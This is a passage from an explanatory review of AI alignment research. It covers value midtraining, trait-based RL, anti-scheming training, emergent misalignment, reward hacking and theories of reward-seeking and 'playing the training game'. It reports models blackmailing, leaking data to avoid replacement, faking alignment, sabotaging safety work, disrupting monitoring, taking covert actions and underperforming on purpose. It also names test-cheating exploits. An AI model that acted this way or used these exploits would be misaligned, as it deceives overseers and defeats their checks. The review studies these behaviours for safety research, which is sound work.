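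The result has proved hard to reproduce. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment with six models. They point out that documents favouring American things could make a model more pro-American by themselves, without affecting what it learns from the chats. To separate the two effects, they measured how strongly each model showed a value, T, with and without the documents and the chats, and calculated

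[T(documents, chats) − T(chats only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)].

In six of the 12 combinations of model and value, the documents clearly had a larger effect on models that also trained on the chats. The difference was marginal in one combination and indistinguishable from zero in the other five. Three models trained on the American documents had stronger pro-American views without the cheese chats than with them. So documents can spread a value to new subjects, but there is less evidence that they determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

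### From single replies to a company's email

Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misconduct. Their spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The models were midtrained on texts about the spec, then trained on conversations in which an assistant followed the spec in a single reply. In the test, a model handling a company's email discovered that it might be replaced. It could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

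Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. A comparison method was based on *deliberative alignment*, in which a model learns from conversations that include written reasoning about the spec. Without the documents, that method left misconduct at 48% and 14%, respectively.

These figures hold up better than the cheese result. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and found that the documents reduced misconduct from 48% to 3% in Qwen2.5, but only from 14% to 11% in Qwen3. More fine-tuning can also close the gap. When Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 conversations, Qwen3 approached zero misconduct with or without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning. Midtraining may mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs, since it matched ordinary fine-tuning with 10 to 60 times less data.

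The test's format was very different from that of the training, which never had the models handle email. But the test tempted them to preserve themselves, and the spec discussed self-preservation at length. The test therefore can't show whether the same documents would make a model more honest about its expenses.

### Rules, reasons and more rules

If language models are capable of something like high-road transfer, explaining the principle behind a rule should make the rule generalize further than stating it alone would. Li and colleagues tested this with three specs built around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. Training used the same amount of data for all three.

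Both longer specs reduced misconduct more than the bare rules did. The spec with reasons was better than the one with subrules at preventing "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

This fits the idea that a reason limits how a model can interpret a rule. A model given only the rule that it must protect confidential data might copy the data somewhere "safer" before its replacement arrives. This would be harder to justify if the model were also given the reason for the rule, which is to keep people in control of the data. But subrules also reduced policy misuse, which is only one kind of bad reasoning. A reason also gives information about cases the rule doesn't mention, so the second spec may have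 covered more of the test.

Baines and colleagues tested whether models follow rules that they have read about but never seen in their fine-tuning examples. In their invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages under a charter, which ignores price and uses criteria such as which crew has had the least work that year. The models read documents covering all seven of the charter's clauses, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, applied the other two clauses in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a copy that had not read about the charter. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%.

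Even this modest transfer depended partly on examples. The documents included worked cases of dispatchers applying the two clauses, and when the team replaced these with general descriptions of the same total length, the benefit shrank in both models. Ordinary midtraining documents may therefore teach partly by example, which makes it harder to attribute their effects to the explanations in them.

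### A few examples that point the other way

The dispatch world also allows a cleaner version of the cheese experiment. The team gave some models documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and others documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. It then trained both groups on 8,192 examples in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew. In this experiment, the documents did determine which goal the model took from ambiguous examples. When following the charter later meant choosing a more expensive crew, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after reading about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after reading about profit.

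The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the other motive. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. So few examples could have this effect because the other 98% didn't indicate which motive was right. A small share of distinguishing levels also had a large effect in CoinRun, but those levels corrected a wrong goal, whereas the misleading examples here could replace a right one.

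Training on the documents protected better against misconduct when the other training examples supported them. In the email test, Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good conversations used to train Qwen2.5 with ones that went against the spec. When they replaced 2%, misconduct rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. When they replaced 20%, it reached 67%, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 didn't return to its original rate until 80% of the conversations went against the spec.

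A model can also keep endorsing a value that it no longer acts on. After training on the 164 contrary examples, the dispatcher endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Similarly, when Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash to have a set of good traits, early versions could describe the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. In the studies of environmental behaviour, people's intentions also changed more than their behaviour.

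Later training may weaken a value even without contradicting it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), the advantage from value documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-following. Reinforcement learning may weaken such values more than fine-tuning on examples does. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned a third model on ambiguous dispatch examples, reading about the charter raised its use of the charter by 34 percentage points. When they used RL without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points. When they used RL with written reasoning, the model often used ideas from the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

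### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a larger test of whether training a model on documents about AI changes how it behaves after RL. The test used three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, including news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. Another was trained on the same number of documents about AI systems that behaved badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

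On multiple-choice questions about fictional situations like those in the documents, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI did best and the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AI did worst. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less like the documents.

On more realistic chats, the two kinds of documents had similar effects on all but two tests. The copy trained on documents about good behaviour did better on a blackmail scenario but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. Both copies scored at least as well as the one trained on neither kind. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI misconduct of any kind may make the subject more salient. On tests with tools, such as tasks that allowed a model to falsify logs or cheat on impossible programming problems, the three copies' average scores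 did not differ significantly. Continued RL affected these results more than the documents did.

OpenAI's experiment differed from Li and colleagues' in three ways that could explain the opposite results. OpenAI's documents told stories about fictional AI systems, whereas Li and colleagues' explained the principles the model was supposed to follow. OpenAI also gave its models no examples of good conduct after the documents. Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor examples alone came close to the effect of both together, so OpenAI may have left out a necessary step. Finally, OpenAI's models went through extensive RL, while Li and colleagues tested theirs right after fine-tuning.

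The tests also differed. Li and colleagues tested only self-preservation, the subject of their spec, while OpenAI tested many kinds of conduct. OpenAI's most similar test was the blackmail scenario, and the good documents did help there. But OpenAI trained only one model in each condition, so a difference on one test may be due to chance.

A model's existing beliefs may also matter. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used documents to link cheating during a model's training to particular ethical views, and the model adopted those views after it learned to cheat. But documents presenting cheating as acceptable didn't stop the model's misconduct from spreading beyond the training tasks, a problem known as emergent misalignment. They conclude that documents create new associations more easily than they override old ones. Models' training data already includes a great deal about dangerous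 AI, whereas the dispatch charter was new to them.

No experiment has yet varied these differences one at a time. OpenAI's result is good evidence that the effect of training on one kind of document doesn't last through one kind of later training, but it doesn't show whether documents about the model's own principles would have a more lasting effect at that scale.

### Rewarding good traits

In June 2026 OpenAI published an experiment that taught a language model values in one setting and measured them in another, which none of the studies of honesty in people had done. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary RL run with conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about serious harm. The conversations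 covered 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, and a grader scored each reply against criteria written for that situation.

In one test conversation, a student had lost the data for a lab report due in 45 minutes and asked for something honest that wouldn't ruin the grade. The comparison model, which had the same amount of RL but without the trait conversations, suggested including typical values labelled as illustrative. The trait-trained model advised the student to hand in an incomplete report, ask the teacher how to proceed, and not invent numbers.

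On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The team then ran 53 other evaluations, covering matters such as deception, reward hacking and medical advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were significant. The model did not improve on the other nine evaluations, and on three of those it did significantly worse. The paper doesn't identify the nine, so readers can't tell whether they have something in common that would show where the transfer stops.

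Another run used only conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, with an average gain of 11.3 points. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 14% to 40%. A run that left out health and science still improved results on health. The training and test domains were further apart here than in any of the other experiments.

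In a further control, the team trained a model on the same trait conversations but rewarded it only for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of 10 representative evaluations, while the original trait training significantly improved seven. So the gains depended on what the graders rewarded, not just on the new situations. Adding varied environments with ordinary task rewards probably won't bring the same benefit.

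Some of the improvement comes from more frequent refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusal rate in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the models only where neither had refused. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average, but seven of the 20 tested the trained traits directly. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and on two tests of deception it was close to zero. Some of the excluded refusals may have been the right response, so this comparison could understate the benefit.

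The model may also have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used material from real ChatGPT traffic, which should look less like a test. The model improved on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average. The average for the other 37 works out at about 11.5 points. Real conversations may offer less room for improvement, so the gap doesn't prove that recognising tests inflated the other scores. The 3.6-point figure is still the safer guide to what users would notice.

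The team also asked whether alignment tests measure anything in common. Across 13 OpenAI models, the average rank correlation between 33 tests was 0.107, lower than the 0.20 that Hartshorne and May found between tests of children's conduct. A single factor still accounted for 28% of the variation, more than chance would produce. These results are much weaker evidence of how far training spreads than the health-only run.

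### Training against covert action

A narrower training programme targeted *scheming*, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding them from people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a task, as a measurable proxy for scheming. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles against these actions and trained the models to reason about those principles before acting.

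On varied tests unlike the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests differed in tasks and tools, but they all measured the kind of conduct the principles prohibited. The results are therefore strong evidence that one value can spread to new situations, but little evidence about whether other values spread with it.

The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and when the researchers changed this reasoning, they found that such awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests, in which case the rates of covert action would be higher in ordinary use.

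Jagadeesh and colleagues ran tests from the same suite on their trait-trained model. Its overall score improved, but on tasks that neither model refused, the two models scored almost the same (0.549 and 0.551). Broad training in good traits apparently made the model more likely to refuse such tasks, but no more open when it accepted them.

### Do reasons carry values further than examples?

The most direct evidence that giving reasons helps comes from comparing bare rules with explained ones. But explanations are evidently not necessary for far transfer, because the health-only run produced the widest spread using rewards for good replies instead of documents explaining principles. The model may have inferred a general principle from the rewards, or the training may have strengthened a general tendency towards honesty that the model had already learned from text. The second process would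 resemble low-road transfer, which involves no deliberate abstraction.

Google DeepMind's experiment also supports training on examples. The team trained Gemini on single replies to people facing difficult decisions, then tested it on four very different tasks. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions, and in another it had to meet a performance target without breaking rules. Fine-tuning on example replies improved results on all four tests, while fine-tuning on documents about the traits improved results on most. The team had spent weeks getting the documents to work at all, so better documents might have done more.

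Training on examples can also spread behavior the developers never intended. When the same team trained a model to ask for clarification whenever a request was ambiguous, it began asking for clarification even when the request was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model learned to ask every time. Explaining when a clarifying question is useful might have prevented this, though the team didn't test that.

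None of these studies cleanly separates the effect of reasons from the effect of examples. The documents that explain a value often include worked cases, and the examples often include reasoning. Adding reasons usually also changes how many situations the training covers. A better experiment would train models on the same examples with and without reasons, and keep worked cases out of the explanations. It would test the models in situations where the wording of a rule and its purpose call for different actions.

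The table compares the main experiments by the distance between training and test.

| Study | What the researchers trained | How far away the test was | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, cheese | Documents giving a reason for a preference, then chats about cheese | Other products and political opinions | The value in the documents, though a replication on six models had mixed results |
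| Li and colleagues, email | Documents about a spec, then single replies that followed it | An agent with tools, facing a temptation that the spec discussed | Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
| OpenAI | Documents about good or bad AI systems, then RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning | Similar multiple-choice questions, then realistic chats and tasks with tools | A difference on the similar questions, but no consistent difference on the realistic tests |
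| Jagadeesh and colleagues | RL in which 5% of the data rewarded good traits | 53 other evaluations, or 19 outside health after training on health alone | Improvements on 44 of 53 and on 17 of 19, partly through more refusals |
| Schoen and colleagues | Principles against covert action, with reasoning about them | New tasks testing the same kind of conduct | Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% and from 8.7% to 0.3%, perhaps partly because the models recognised tests |

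## Does cheating learned in one environment spread to others?

Training can also teach a model things its developers never intended. A model that earns reward by cheating on programming tasks may learn only a few tricks for passing tests, or it may become less honest in general.

### From insecure code to broad misconduct

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case, found by accident, of bad behaviour spreading from one task to others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). It gave answers like these 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and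 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to misconduct in unrelated situations.

The result surprised people because the model only needed to learn to write worse code. The examples contained nothing about Nazis or enslaving anyone, and were a tiny amount of data compared with the model's original training. Insecure code also has few elements in common with advice about boredom, so Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected little transfer.

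In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the experiments, Evans describes several controls. Models trained on secure code didn't misbehave, and models trained on the same kind of insecure code rarely did if the user in the training examples had asked for it and given a reason. The original insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, so the training hadn't just switched off its safeguards.

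### Cheating in Anthropic's training environments

Betley's team put the bad examples in the training data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether the same thing could happen when RL rewards a model for cheating. They used programming environments from Claude's training.

The model could pass the automatic tests in these environments without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before the tests ran or returning an object that counted as equal to any expected answer. Models weren't yet good enough to find all the exploits unaided, so the team told the model about them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes two ways of doing this: training the model on invented articles and blog posts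 that explained the exploits, and explaining them in the prompt. Training on the articles alone didn't increase misconduct in Anthropic's model.

During RL the model learned to cheat almost constantly. At that point, its misconduct rose sharply on all the team's tests, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* reports that the model pretended to share its developers' values, sabotaged safety research, disrupted monitoring, cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and reasoned about harmful goals. According to Rebholz (2025), the model hid its real intentions in 50% of its responses on one test, and when the researchers asked it to help with code for their own safety study, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

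Even when the model behaved well, its reasons were not always good. In one scenario, a hacking group offered to free the model from its restrictions if it gave the group secret access to a customer database. The model declined, but its written reasoning showed that it did so because it thought it might get caught.

Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewards chat replies that people prefer. This made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming and other agentic work, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Testing only conversations would have missed the problem. More varied safety training worked better, which fits Anthropic's later finding that training in chats alone was not enough for agentic settings.

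### Why permission helps

Another remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, was to add a sentence to the training prompt saying that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it misbehaved far less elsewhere. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating produced much more misconduct. Anthropic now uses inoculation prompting when training Claude, as a backstop against cheating that it fails to detect.

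This makes sense if training examples act as evidence about what kind of character the model should play. Each example changes the odds between a malicious character M and a well-meaning character W, just as behaviour changes the odds between two goals. Suppose M would leave a hidden flaw in someone's code half the time, and W only 5% of the time. Each hidden flaw then multiplies the odds of M over W by ten. If the user has asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it, so the odds barely change. The odds also barely change when the model cheats with permission. Cheating despite a prohibition is stronger evidence for M, because W would hardly ever do it.

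This is only an analogy. After 6,000 examples the odds of M would be overwhelming, but Betley's model gave bad answers to only a minority of questions.

Two papers called *Inoculation Prompting* offer an explanation that doesn't involve characters. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) argue that the instruction narrows the gap between how the model already behaves and how training pushes it to behave. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) sketch this mathematically. Suppose training rewards a model for cheating every time, and the model already cheats 80% of the time when told to. Training then has to add only 20 percentage points, and only a fraction *k* of that change carries over to situations without the instruction. If *k* is small, however, good behaviour that the model learns under the same instruction will hardly carry over either.

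### Attempts to reproduce the result

Outside researchers couldn't use Claude or Anthropic's environments, so they built their own. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models, two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. When the prompt explained the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat. When the models knew of the exploits only from invented documents, only the Olmo models did.

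Misconduct spread much less consistently. Among the document-trained Olmo models, the average rate across six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. The model with the highest average framed a colleague in 65% of attempts on one test, which accounted for 10.8 of its 12.8 points. A second model with the same training but a different random seed did so in 39% of attempts. Permission to cheat didn't clearly reduce misconduct. Training on the documents increased misconduct in two of the four models before any RL, which hadn't happened in Anthropic's experiments.

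Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and explained how in the prompt. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat and stayed flat in runs where it never learned. When the prompt permitted cheating, models that cheated behaved about as well elsewhere as models that didn't. Jose and Stastny also tried to stop the spread with documents presenting cheating as acceptable, but these made it worse. The model spoke well of cheating, yet after RL its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

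In July 2026 another team reported cheating with almost no broader misconduct. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 using RL alone. Nobody told the models about the exploits, and the environments required many different exploits. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one case it learned to replace a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more in some unfamiliar environments. But their scores on Anthropic's six tests of misconduct stayed close to zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

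| Experiment | Models | How they learned of the exploits | Misconduct beyond cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | An Anthropic model | Documents or prompts | Increased on all tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo and GPT-OSS | Documents, prompts or both | Inconsistent, mostly on two tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | Prompts | Increased clearly |
| July 2026 experiment | GPT-OSS and Kimi | Trial and error | Almost none |

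The most obvious difference is how the models learned about the exploits. A model that reads descriptions of them may see them all as cheating, which it already associates with bad characters, while a model that finds them by trial and error may just see them as ways to pass a test. But when the July team added a prompt calling such exploits unsafe and unacceptable, the models kept cheating and still didn't misbehave elsewhere.

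The choice of model probably matters too. GPT-OSS-120B showed little misconduct in either open experiment that used it, though both models in the July experiment became broadly misaligned when the team fine-tuned them on bad examples. Golechha and colleagues isolated the effect of the model by giving different models the same environments, exploits and prompts, and misconduct rose least in GPT-OSS-120B. The variety of exploits may also matter. A model that uses the same two or three tricks everywhere might come to treat cheating as part of its character, while one that needs dozens might just learn a set of techniques. But none of the four experiments changed only the variety of exploits, or compared exploits that a model was told about with ones it found for itself. Experiments in which misconduct doesn't spread are also less likely to be published, so the published results may overstate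 how often it does.

The ability and the inclination to cheat can both carry over to new exploits, but not always together. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models fine-tuned on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%.

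### What governs the spread

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and trained a separate model on harmful answers in each of the 12 combinations. Misconduct spread easily to other subjects but less easily to other tasks. For example, a model trained to give bad medical tutoring was more likely to give bad tutoring about sport than to write a bad critique of a medical text.

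The team then trained small models on an artificial language, where they could control how similar the tasks were and how well the model had learned them. Misconduct spread further from tasks the model had learned well than from harder ones. The team suggests that a model handles a familiar task in much the same way across subjects, so a change in one subject affects the rest. If this holds for large models, greater skill could make both good and bad conduct spread further, but the correlation covers only six artificial tasks.

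Superficial features of the data also matter. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misconduct dropped greatly when requests for advice were rewritten as coding requests with the same content, or the reverse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the apparent rapid recovery of misaligned models after a few good examples depended largely on the length of the answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly.

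Training on examples of good behavior in other settings can confine misconduct without removing it. Evans points out that a model trained only on insecure code sees no examples of having to behave well, so "be malicious" fits the data as well as "be malicious when coding". Adding ordinary, good conversations to the training data leaves only the second rule consistent with it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this by training GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when asked to write the answer as a piece of code. Even when training on insecure code was followed by 10,000 good conversations, coding cues could still trigger some misconduct.

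Permitting misconduct during training can leave the same kind of trigger. After inoculation prompting, instructions that resembled the permission brought back some misconduct, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when models were trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning, both of which are closer to Anthropic's RL.

### A bad character or a habit of gaming the score?

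Many researchers think that misconduct spreads because the model infers what kind of character it is. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a language model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. OpenAI found evidence for this inside a model, where training on insecure code or incorrect medical advice strengthened what OpenAI called a "misaligned persona". The model trained on insecure code also rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100, though nobody had told it that its code was bad.

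The alternative is that the model learns a general habit of exploiting whatever determines its score. This can't explain Betley's result, because that training had no score to exploit. It also doesn't easily explain why permission helps, since a model with permission gets just as much practice at exploiting tests. But it fits the July experiment well, as well as a larger one at Anthropic. Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside organisations' systems to steal an answer key, which it had never done before this training. It appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader, whereas a generally malicious character would presumably have misbehaved there too.

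OpenAI saw a similar shift when it taught copies of a model that the grader and other authorities wanted different things. As RL went on, the model increasingly did what the grader wanted.

*RL creates split personas*, a post on LessWrong, tries to combine the two explanations. It argues that with enough RL, a model learns to adopt whichever character is most likely to earn reward in a given context. This accounts for models that cheat at programming but are honest in conversation. However, without a way to predict where one context ends and another begins, the idea can be made to fit any result.

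The character explanation also has evidence against it. If all bad training strengthened the same persona, suppressing it should reduce misconduct whichever bad training the model received. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, researchers found the internal pattern associated with misconduct in a model trained on insecure code, but when they removed that pattern from a copy trained on bad medical advice, misconduct increased. Giordani (2025) argues instead in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that narrow training weakens earlier safety training, but Evans reports that models with no safety training also become misaligned.

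Cheating can spread because a model infers from its training that it has a bad character, or because it learns a habit of gaming the score. The first explanation fits better when training consists of bad examples or when the model cheats in ways it recognises as wrong. The second fits better after long RL in many environments that tolerate cheating, and the model may then look normal on ordinary tests of character.

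### Do unintended goals spread further than intended ones?

The experiment by Askin and colleagues allows the closest comparison. Misconduct learned from harmful training in one combination of subject and task spread unevenly to the others. Training the misaligned models on good answers in almost any single combination then brought misconduct close to zero in all of them. Similarly, when a model learned from another model's outputs, an aligned teacher restored nearly all of the student's good conduct, while a misaligned teacher passed on only part of its misconduct.

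This suggests that good conduct spreads further, but the models had already learned it in extensive safety training, so the good answers only had to restore it. The answer lengths are another reason to be cautious about quick fixes.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment suggests the opposite. A model that learned to cheat at programming also misbehaved in conversation, but safety training in conversation improved its behavior only there. However, the two kinds of training differed in method and amount, and a more varied version of the safety training worked better.

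The models' starting points also distort the comparison. Released models rarely misbehave, so a rise from almost 0% to 5.9% is striking, while good training has little room to improve them. OpenAI's trait training used only conversations about health but improved results well outside health, so intended values can spread widely too. A fair test would start with a model trained in neither direction, teach one copy good conduct and another bad conduct using the same tasks and equal amounts of data, and give both the same tests. None of these experiments did that, and together they don't support a general rule that unintended goals spread further than intended ones.

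Developers still have reason to worry more about unintended goals than intended ones, because they choose where to teach good conduct, but a model can learn to cheat wherever the scoring has a flaw. Many of those flaws are in programming and other agentic tasks, which safety training has often left out.

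## Does training across many environments teach agents to seek reward itself?

Varied training usually discourages proxy goals. An agent that has learned to run right instead of to get the coin loses reward as soon as the coin is somewhere else. But one proxy goal, doing whatever scores well, fits every environment developers can build, because every environment has a score. An agent with this goal never loses reward by pursuing it, as long as it can work out what earns the score.

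### Three environments and four goals

Suppose developers train a language model in three environments. In the first, it repairs programs, and automatic tests score the result. In the second, it helps customers, who then rate it. In the third, it looks up facts for users, who often suggest a wrong answer. A grader scores its reply by comparing it with the correct answer. Assume for now that every score is right. For example, customers give a high rating only if the model has solved their problem.

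| Goal | Repairing programs | Helping customers | Looking up facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the tests pass | Scores well | Fails, because there are no tests | Fails, because there are no tests |
| Please the person in the conversation | Fails, because nobody is there to please | Scores well | Fails when it confirms a wrong guess |
| Do the task as the developers intended | Scores well | Scores well | Scores well |
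| Do whatever scores well | Scores well | Scores well | Scores well |

If the developers used only the programs or only the customers, three of the four goals would fit. With all three environments, only the intended goal and the goal of scoring well still fit. Adding a hundred more environments with correct scores wouldn't distinguish these two goals, because both would lead to the same actions in every environment.

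Suppose customers also give high ratings to a model that promises a refund the company doesn't offer. A model with the intended goal tells them the truth and gets a lower rating, while a model whose goal is to score well makes the promise. This situation distinguishes the two goals but rewards the wrong one. Most proxy goals lose reward once training includes situations that distinguish them from the intended goal, but the goal of scoring well doesn't, because a model that pursues it will do whatever scores well.

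A few wrong scores may not matter, because training is imprecise. If 1% of tasks have a flaw like the refund and an honest model loses half a point on each, its average is 0.005 below the maximum. Training that stops within 0.02 of the maximum could still produce the honest model. If 10% of tasks have such flaws, the honest model's average is 0.05 below the maximum, which is too low for this training to produce it. When both goals score within the margin, the outcome depends on which one the model learns more easily.

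### Playing the training game

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) applies this reasoning to an imaginary company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks and has people judge the results. The variety makes Alex versatile, and Alex also learns how its own training works, partly because its tasks include AI research. It then earns the most reward by "playing the training game", making its behaviour look as good as possible to its evaluators and knowingly ignoring their intentions whenever that earns more reward. For example, if the evaluators hold a mistaken belief, Alex scores better by agreeing with them than by correcting them.

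Cotra considered several remedies, including more diverse training, better-informed evaluators and tests that tempt Alex to misbehave. These would make Alex behave better in most everyday situations, but it would still have an incentive to work out what its evaluators reward. At best, honesty could earn as much reward as playing the game, and only if Alex never met a situation in training where it could see that dishonesty would earn more. Even then, Cotra thought Alex would be more likely to play the game, but did not defend this view in the essay. The scenario also assumes that the company takes only basic precautions.

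Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), distinguishes models that value reward for its own sake from models that seek it as a means to something else. A model of the second kind might seek a high score because it expects a low one to leave it, or other AI systems with similar values, with less power later. Carlsmith calls such models "schemers". The last row of the table therefore covers models with very different final motives.

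In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) explain why new environments might favour general motives such as seeking reward. A model in an unfamiliar environment has no habit that fits, but it may be able to tell what would score well. If it acts on that, training strengthens the general motive instead of a habit specific to that environment.

They also point out that a set of narrow motives could earn just as much reward. In their example, a model could try to pass tests when there are tests, please customers when there are customers, and give correct answers when asked for a fact. Such a set is more likely to be enough if developers use only a few scoring methods, so the number of scoring methods may matter more than the number of environments. A thousand programming environments that all use automatic tests give a model little reason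 to learn anything more general than passing tests.

Other considerations are mixed. A single general motive may be simpler for a network to represent, but habits are faster because they need no reasoning about the score. Models also keep many tendencies from the text they were first trained on, and often finish training without trying some kinds of cheating that would have raised their score. Developers test models before release, which puts openly reward-seeking models at a disadvantage. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the theory leaves out how a model might change its motives by reflecting on them.

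### Does a reward have to become a goal?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with rewards doesn't usually produce an agent that wants reward. Suppose a developer rewards a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The reward arrives while the robot is recognising trash and moving it, so training strengthens those activities. If the robot later learns that pressing a button delivers reward, it has no particular reason to do so, because it has never acted for the sake of reward and pressing the button puts away no trash.

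Turner also rejects the idea that selecting for high reward must select for agents that want reward. Such selection equally favours anything that reliably occurs with reward. For example, if the target is always the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects.

Varied training weakens this objection because fewer things accompany reward in every environment. Turner concedes that when an agent learns tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task may strengthen thoughts about reward, while each strengthens its own habits only in its own context. But the same training also selects for agents that just do each rewarded activity, much like Mallen and Shlegeris's patchwork.

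The argument about the robot assumes that the robot isn't already thinking about reward when training begins. This assumption is less plausible for a language model, which has read about rewards, graders and AI training before its reinforcement learning starts. Turner's essay explicitly excludes this case from its analysis.

Turner also counts an agent as a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A model that cheats on programming tests may only have the goal of passing them, so ordinary reward hacking doesn't refute Turner's view. The experiments that follow use looser standards. They mostly test whether models aim for a grader's approval, not whether they pursue the reward signal itself.

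### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

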